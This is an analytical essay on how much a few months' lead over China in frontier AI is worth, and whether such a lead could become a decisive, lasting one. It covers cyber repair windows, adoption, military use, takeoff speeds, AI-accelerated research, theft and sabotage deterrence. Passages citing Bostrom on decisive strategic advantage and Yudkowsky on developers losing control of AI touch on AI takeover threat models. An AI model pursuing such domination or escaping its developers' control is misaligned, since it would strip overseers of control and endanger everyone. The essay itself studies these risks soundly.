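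The usual measure of a lead, the backward-looking lag, is slow to show that a stop has shortened the lead. Suppose a leader is three months ahead, both sides progress at the same pace, and the leader stops for a month. The forward-looking lag falls to two months by the end of the stop. But the backward-looking lag stays at three months until two months after work resumes, because until then the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before stopping. A government that watched only the backward-looking lag could wrongly conclude that the stop had not shortened the lead.

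American policy in 2026 mostly delayed the use of models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework, under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Companies could keep training new models during that time.

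The government also went beyond voluntary review. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's title reflects the view that this is licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

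The withdrawal lasted 19 days, about a fifth of a three-month lead. The United States would have lost that much of its lead if all American development had stopped, but a ban on offering a model does not prevent its developer from working on the next one. Other American companies could also carry on, and the national lead depends on the best of them. The direct harm fell mainly on customers. Any defenders who lost access would have lost 19 days, or 13%, of the 143-day window for repairing software.

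Caution in one country can also send users to another country's models. Axios reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after guardrails prevented it from using American models for this. But followers sometimes delay releases too. Z.ai's two-week wait would have offset nearly half of the time that a 30-day American review would have cut from the public lead.

A few months can be enough for a bounded task such as building safeguards against misuse. In late May Anthropic thought that no company had safeguards strong enough for a public release of a model like Mythos Preview. It released the comparably capable Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how long it would take to make far more capable models safe, so the second step of the procedure can't be completed for that use. A longer lead would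 give more time for the work but might still not be enough.

### Spreading AI through an economy

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain lasting power from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through many industries, not by inventing it first. He points out that Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the stronger industrial economy partly because it spread mechanised production more widely and trained more engineers to adapt it. A century later Japan led in several electronics industries, while America made better use of computers across its economy.

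If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months between models matters very little, because such technologies take decades to spread. The economic historian Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half some twenty years later. Manufacturers had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit, and getting a motor six months earlier would have made little difference.

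America's lead in models also does not extend to adoption. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, cites Stanford figures that put the United States 24th in the world, with 28% adoption, compared with 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates. Neither of those countries builds models that rival the best American ones. Having the best models therefore doesn't guarantee wide use of them, though these figures don't show whether America is ahead of China in adoption.

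The strongest reason to expect faster adoption this time is that AI is software. A company that already uses a model over the internet can switch to a better one in days, whereas a factory owner switching to electricity had to install new motors. Autonomous agents may also do some of the adoption work, such as connecting a model to old databases. They can't so easily change who is legally responsible for a decision, or persuade a hospital to trust a machine. AI will therefore probably be adopted faster than electricity was, but much more slowly than new models are released.

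### Military use

The Cipher Brief calls a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces take years to turn AI into an advantage in battle. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that the main obstacle is the gap between a prototype and a system that people trust in operations. Closing that gap takes clean data, secure places to run the model, clear authority to use it and connections to old equipment.

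Some of the obstacles are physical. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows access only through the cloud, and an enemy would try to cut that connection in a war. In March 2026 the US Army announced a project to build AI that works with poor communications or none, but the project was still at an early stage when The Cipher Brief described it. Disputes can also interrupt adoption. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks, but the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

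Anthropic, by contrast, argues in its essay that a government with a model that reaches a new level in targeting, finding vulnerabilities or coordinating drone swarms can field it in "weeks, not years". It also says that China's army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles. Anthropic was arguing for stricter controls on China, so it had a reason to stress how quickly a rival could use a new model.

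Both estimates can be right because they describe different stages. Building AI into an armed force for the first time takes years, while updating the model in a working system may take weeks. Suppose the leader gets a new model in month 0 and the follower gets an equally good one in month 6.

| Situation | Leader fields it | Follower fields it |
|---|---|---|
| Both need three years to build the system | Month 36 | Month 42 |
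| The leader needs three years, the follower two | Month 36 | Month 30 |
| Both have working systems and need a month to update them | Month 1 | Month 7 |

In the second row, the country with the worse model in month 0 is the first to field the new one. Estes likewise argues that once models are good enough, a three-month gap can disappear if the other side deploys them faster. In the third row, the leader repeatedly gets the full benefit of its six-month lead, as long as it stays ahead.

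Hacking is the military use closest to the third row, because it needs little new equipment and intelligence agencies already have staff who do it. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, China's government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. The same reasoning applies to American agencies and Chinese networks. A few months could be enough to break into many systems, and an agency might still have access to them after the lead ends.

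### Negotiating with China

Bessent made his claim about bargaining power on 14 May, during President Trump's visit to Beijing. He told CNBC that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" about AI "because we are in the lead". According to a Reuters report carried by The Daily Signal, the two governments planned a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. Bessent said that America would put its own practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

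Anthropic also thinks that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when America has a large advantage. A large advantage gives the leader more to offer and the follower more reason to worry about what the leader will do if there is no agreement.

Others think parity makes agreement easier, because a leader has little reason to accept limits on itself and a follower will be reluctant to sign anything that keeps it in second place. The nuclear record gives this view some support. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, while only America had the bomb. The two countries signed their first agreement to limit long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. But they had agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, when America was well ahead, so parity is not always necessary.

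The Beijing talks can't settle the question, because nobody can observe how China would have behaved if it had led. Both governments had reason to fear criminals with powerful hacking tools, whoever was ahead. The summit also dealt with tariffs, rare earths and Taiwan, and the United States had just cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. China may have agreed to discuss AI for any of these reasons.

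The result Bessent announced was a plan for a protocol, much less than an agreement with obligations. The plan, whatever its status by then, did not stop Z.ai from releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 about three and a half months later. The release gave non-state groups the kind of tool that the protocol was supposed to keep from them.

Repairs have to be finished before attackers get a particular tool, but a country can negotiate with the same advantage for years if it stays a steady distance ahead. The missile talks that led to the 1972 agreement took two and a half years. But a lead of a few months gives the leader little bargaining power if the follower expects to match each new model soon, because the follower can wait.

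### Which uses fit

The table uses four months as the low end for both cyber skills and general ability.

| Use | Time needed | Is a four-month lead enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A company repairing its own software | Weeks to write the fixes, about three months to install them | Yes, if work starts at once |
| Repairing open-source software | Probably years at the pace of 2026 | No, except for the most important flaws |
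| Government review before release | Up to 30 days | Yes, especially if development continues |
| Building safeguards against misuse | About two months for Mythos Preview's level | Yes |
| Making far more capable models safe | Unknown | Nobody can say |
| Hacking a rival's systems | Probably weeks | Yes |
| Updating AI in existing military systems | Weeks, according to Anthropic | Yes, but the advantage is temporary |
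| Building AI into armed forces | Years | No |
| Spreading AI through an economy | Decades for earlier technologies, probably less for AI | No, speed of adoption matters more |
| Negotiating limits with China | Months to years | Only if the lead lasts throughout, and perhaps not then |

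## Judging whether a short lead can become a lasting one

These uses all treat a lead as temporary. A lead of a few months would be worth far more if it could grow until nobody could catch up. Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race makes sense only if something like that can happen. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) makes a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries began to grow much faster than the rest of the world.

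The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that a short lead can become a lasting one in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The title refers to AI that is far better than people at nearly everything. Bostrom asked whether the leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technology and other strengths "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

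### Comparing the lead with the length of the rise

Bostrom thought that whether a short lead lasts depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence, which he called the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts two months and the leader is six months ahead, the leader finishes four months before the follower starts. If it lasts three years, the follower is also taking off for the last 30 of the leader's 36 months. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting days or weeks would probably leave one project in front, one lasting months or years could go either way, and one lasting decades probably would not.

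How fast capability rises also determines how much a given lead is worth. If capability has a natural unit, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, and doubles every d months, a six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2^(6/d).

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times |
| 2 months | 8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

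The top two rows are close to METR's earlier and more recent doubling times for task length. In the bottom row, when the follower's models can do a task that takes a person one working day, the leader's can do one that takes about three months.

In every row, the lead is six months, meaning the follower reaches the leader's present level six months from now. Bostrom's argument therefore also requires the leader to use those months to stop the follower. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for 49 months and did not stop the Soviet Union from building one. Bostrom considered this objection and thought that uncertainty, internal disagreement and the expected drawbacks would restrain a superintelligent AI less than they restrain a human government.

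### Gradual and sudden takeoff

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early researchers on AI safety, have argued for years about whether AI takeoff will be gradual or sudden. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano defined a gradual takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Growth would average about 19% a year over those four years, several times the modern rate, before any year of 100% growth.

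Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI that transforms research, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very useful. He also argues that competition among many companies leaves few big, easy improvements for one of them to find alone. Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue that a modest change in design can have enormous effects. Human and chimpanzee brains are fairly similar, but only humans went to the Moon. He also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission causes, on average, slightly less than one more and explodes if it causes slightly more than one.

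If Christiano is right, a country that leads by a few months has somewhat better AI than its rivals, but they also have powerful AI and can use it to defend themselves and catch up. If Yudkowsky is right, a few months could put the leader past a threshold while the follower has nothing comparable. But Yudkowsky doesn't think this would benefit the leading country, because he expects its developers to lose control of the AI.

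In 2022 Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, which by Bayes' rule should about double the odds on Yudkowsky's view. But broad capability indices have looked more like what Christiano expected. Even Mythos Preview was only about five months early, much less than a sudden takeoff would require.

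A gradual takeoff can still come soon. In a November interview titled *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano now sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies do not slow down.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Both men's arguments involve a feedback loop in which better AI does better AI research. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings used for the estimate, and people still supervised the work.

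The share of work Claude does differs from the speed-up it provides. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, one task after another, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. Code output can overstate the speed-up. In an example from the discussion of Kwa's post on Anthropic's figures, coding takes half of researchers' time and nothing can replace the other half. Even if coding took no time, useful output could at most double, and any code written beyond that point would have little value.

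Measured progress is better evidence. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that finding does not by itself identify the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR's rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

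Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double its pace. For example, if training compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve tenfold each year, algorithmic progress has to become 2.7 times as fast.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so

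Speed of algorithmic progress = constant × √(research work × experiment compute)

With the same compute, researchers then have to get about seven times (2.7²) as much done. Cotra's own estimate is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because good ideas get harder to find. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

It is very uncertain how much AI progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fivefold speed-up in researchers' work would be enough to double the rate of progress. Anthropic had earlier said that doubling it would take about ten times the roughly fourfold gain it was seeing, which would mean a speed-up of about fortyfold.

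Researchers also need to choose good experiments. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic test that compared Claude with human researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice of next step was as good as the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which this feedback loop makes progress much faster still. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a 10–20% chance that such a loop will produce AI better than any human expert within about three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

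The main disagreement is whether AI could keep improving itself with a fixed number of chips. Erdil doubts a scenario in which better AI uses the same chips so efficiently that a company makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. A follower six months behind would then be behind by ten years of progress at the old pace. If experiments are the bottleneck, progress is much slower. In Cotra's formula, researchers who get a hundred times as much done on the same chips improve algorithms only ten times as fast.

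Earlier in 2026, Patel, the host, thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics persuaded him, because much AI research also consists of searching for ideas whose results a computer can check. This is a good argument for well-defined problems, but testing some research ideas takes months of training and costs far more than checking a proof.

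In September, the economics writer Noah Smith published a guest post by Ramez Naam arguing that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that safety discussions should focus on the question at all. Google DeepMind had also found no significant overall acceleration in its own research in October.

However, forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3.

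Even a strong feedback loop doesn't lengthen the lag by itself. If each country's pace depends only on how good its AI already is, the follower gets the same acceleration when it reaches the same level. The lag in months grows only if the leader has something the follower can't get later, such as more chips, or if the leader blocks the follower.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country could also gain a decisive advantage through its economy. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers growth after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do the work people do. A country could then invest its output in more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so its growth would speed up. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect growth to speed up significantly.

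In Forethought's equation, output after t years is Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t), where Y₀ is starting output and k determines how fast output grows. If the follower starts at 1 and the leader at 2, with k at 0.05, they initially grow at 5% and 10% a year.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 9.9 | 200 | 2.0 | 101 |

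The follower is ten years behind throughout, but its share of their combined output falls from a third to about 1%. The equation gives infinite output in year 10, so physical limits would have to slow growth before then.

Trade weakens the argument that a short lead can become a lasting one. America produces about a quarter of world output, and if the rest of the world traded among itself, it would be the larger economy and would grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to pull away. Forethought thinks AI could raise America's share above half, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. America and its allies together already produce more than half.

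Forethought finds copying a more convincing objection. American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A German factory could use American AI to build better robots, and the robots would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely way to do this is for America and its allies to extend their chip controls.

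In a reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argues that leaks would become rare once AIs replaced human researchers, because no person would know the secrets. The commenter thinks a head start of years would let even a small country outgrow the rest of the world, and a head start of months might be enough, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

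*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models two competing economies and the gaps between them in technology, use of AI and hardware. Across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, small leads either fade or grow into dominance. They can grow without an intelligence explosion if widespread use generates data that improve the AI systems, or if profits pay for more chips. The follower does best by acting while the gap is small. The study assumes that AGI works reliably and can replace human labour perfectly, so it shows how dominance could arise but not how likely it is.

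### Theft, copying and chips

Stealing a model's weights (its parameters) could end a lead at once. Christiano thinks the security of leading laboratories is too weak to prevent this. In his view, they should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect both their weights and their methods. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligent model during an intelligence explosion, and American companies would then find it much harder to slow down for safety.

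Anyone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run the model. With far less compute than America, China could run fewer copies to do research, so its progress would be slower. Stolen weights also go out of date within months unless the thief can improve them.

If the leader's advantage comes from automated research, selling access to the models that do it lets followers copy part of that advantage without theft. Anthropic warns in its essay on 2028 that Chinese laboratories could use American models to speed up their own research. A company can prevent this by keeping its best models for itself, but then it gives up the revenue that pays for chips.

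A shortage of chips can slow the leader's takeoff and give followers time to catch up, but it can also preserve the lead of whoever has the most chips. Anthropic expects a compute advantage to matter more for finding better algorithms as models do more of the research. It still describes the competition as ongoing and rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good.

### Deterrence by sabotage

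Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would try to stop one country from pulling far ahead. They expect a threatened state to spy on the leading project, then sabotage it through hacking, and if necessary attack its data centres. Because each side knows this, they argue, neither can safely bid for dominance. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

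Critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, think the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody has defined when an AI project becomes intolerable, and a breakthrough in algorithms is hard to see from outside. So a state might strike too late, or strike a harmless project and start a war. Developers can also spread training over several sites and keep copies of model weights, so an attack may only delay them.

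"Superintelligence Strategy" relies on espionage to warn governments that a rival is nearing a decisive lead, and proposes making threats of sabotage clearer and building data centres away from cities. Weak security at AI laboratories makes it plausible that spies would provide that warning. But if a takeoff lasted two months, a government would have only those two months to notice it, agree on what it meant and act.

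A follower may only need to delay the leader to draw level. If sabotage delays a leader by six months when it is six months ahead, the lead is gone, as long as the leader doesn't sabotage the follower in return. A short lead is therefore easier to cancel by sabotage than a long one, but the follower has less reason to take the risk if it expects to catch up anyway.

### A model of racing and safety

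Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how a close race affects safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that the AI is safe equals that team's safety level, and an unsafe AI causes a disaster for everyone.

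A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. If the teams know each other's skill, the leader chooses

Safety = skill lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

If the leader chose more safety than this, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety just enough to win. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

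| Skill lead | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The skill lead can be read as the lead in months divided by the number of months full safety would take. If full safety takes a year, a three-month lead gives a skill lead of 0.25, and the chance of disaster at full enmity is 75%. If full safety takes four months, the same lead gives 0.75, and the chance falls to 25%.

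The model supports Anthropic's claim that a close race makes caution harder. In the model, halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead, so reducing enmity is a second remedy. According to Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that America should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that risk tends to rise as teams learn more about each other's skill or their own. Accurate public estimates of the lead could therefore make a race more dangerous.

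The model's numbers are only illustrative. It assumes that safety work always slows a team down, although real companies can gain customers by making their AI models more reliable. Each team makes one choice and can't negotiate, inspect its rivals or change course when a rival does. The teams also agree on the risk, but a real government that considers disaster unlikely may cut safety work even with a long lead. Finally, the model assumes that the first AI settles everything, which is the point in dispute.

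### Signs of a widening lead

A growing gap in points doesn't show that a lead in months is widening. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its pace doubles from 12 to 24 points a year in month 0. The follower either speeds up six months later, when it reaches the same level, or never speeds up.

| Month | Gap if the follower speeds up | Lag | Gap if it never does | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
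| 0 | 6 points | 6 months | 6 points | 6 months |
| 6 | 12 points | 6 months | 12 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 12 points | 6 months | 18 points | 9 months |
| 18 | 12 points | 6 months | 24 points | 12 months |

The two cases are identical for the first six months, and the gap in points doubles in both. An analyst can tell them apart only afterwards, from the lag, and should therefore wait at least one full lag after the leader speeds up before checking whether the follower has sped up too. The analyst should measure the lag on the same index throughout and check whether it keeps growing across several of the follower's releases, because any lag grows between releases.

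Some signs could come earlier. Sytsma suggests watching how fast each side is putting AI to use, how much that use improves its models, and how heavily it invests in hardware. It would also matter if AI led a rising share of research in America but not in China, or if American companies increasingly kept their best models for internal use. In the second case, public scores would understate China's lag, so inspections like METR's at Anthropic would be more informative.

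METR dates Anthropic's faster progress from October 2025. If China were following the same curve six months behind, its progress should have sped up around April 2026. In July, Kimi K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the old Chinese trend line. This is weak evidence that the lead is widening, because it comes from one model only three months after the expected change. The American speed-up is also smaller when the estimate includes all developers.
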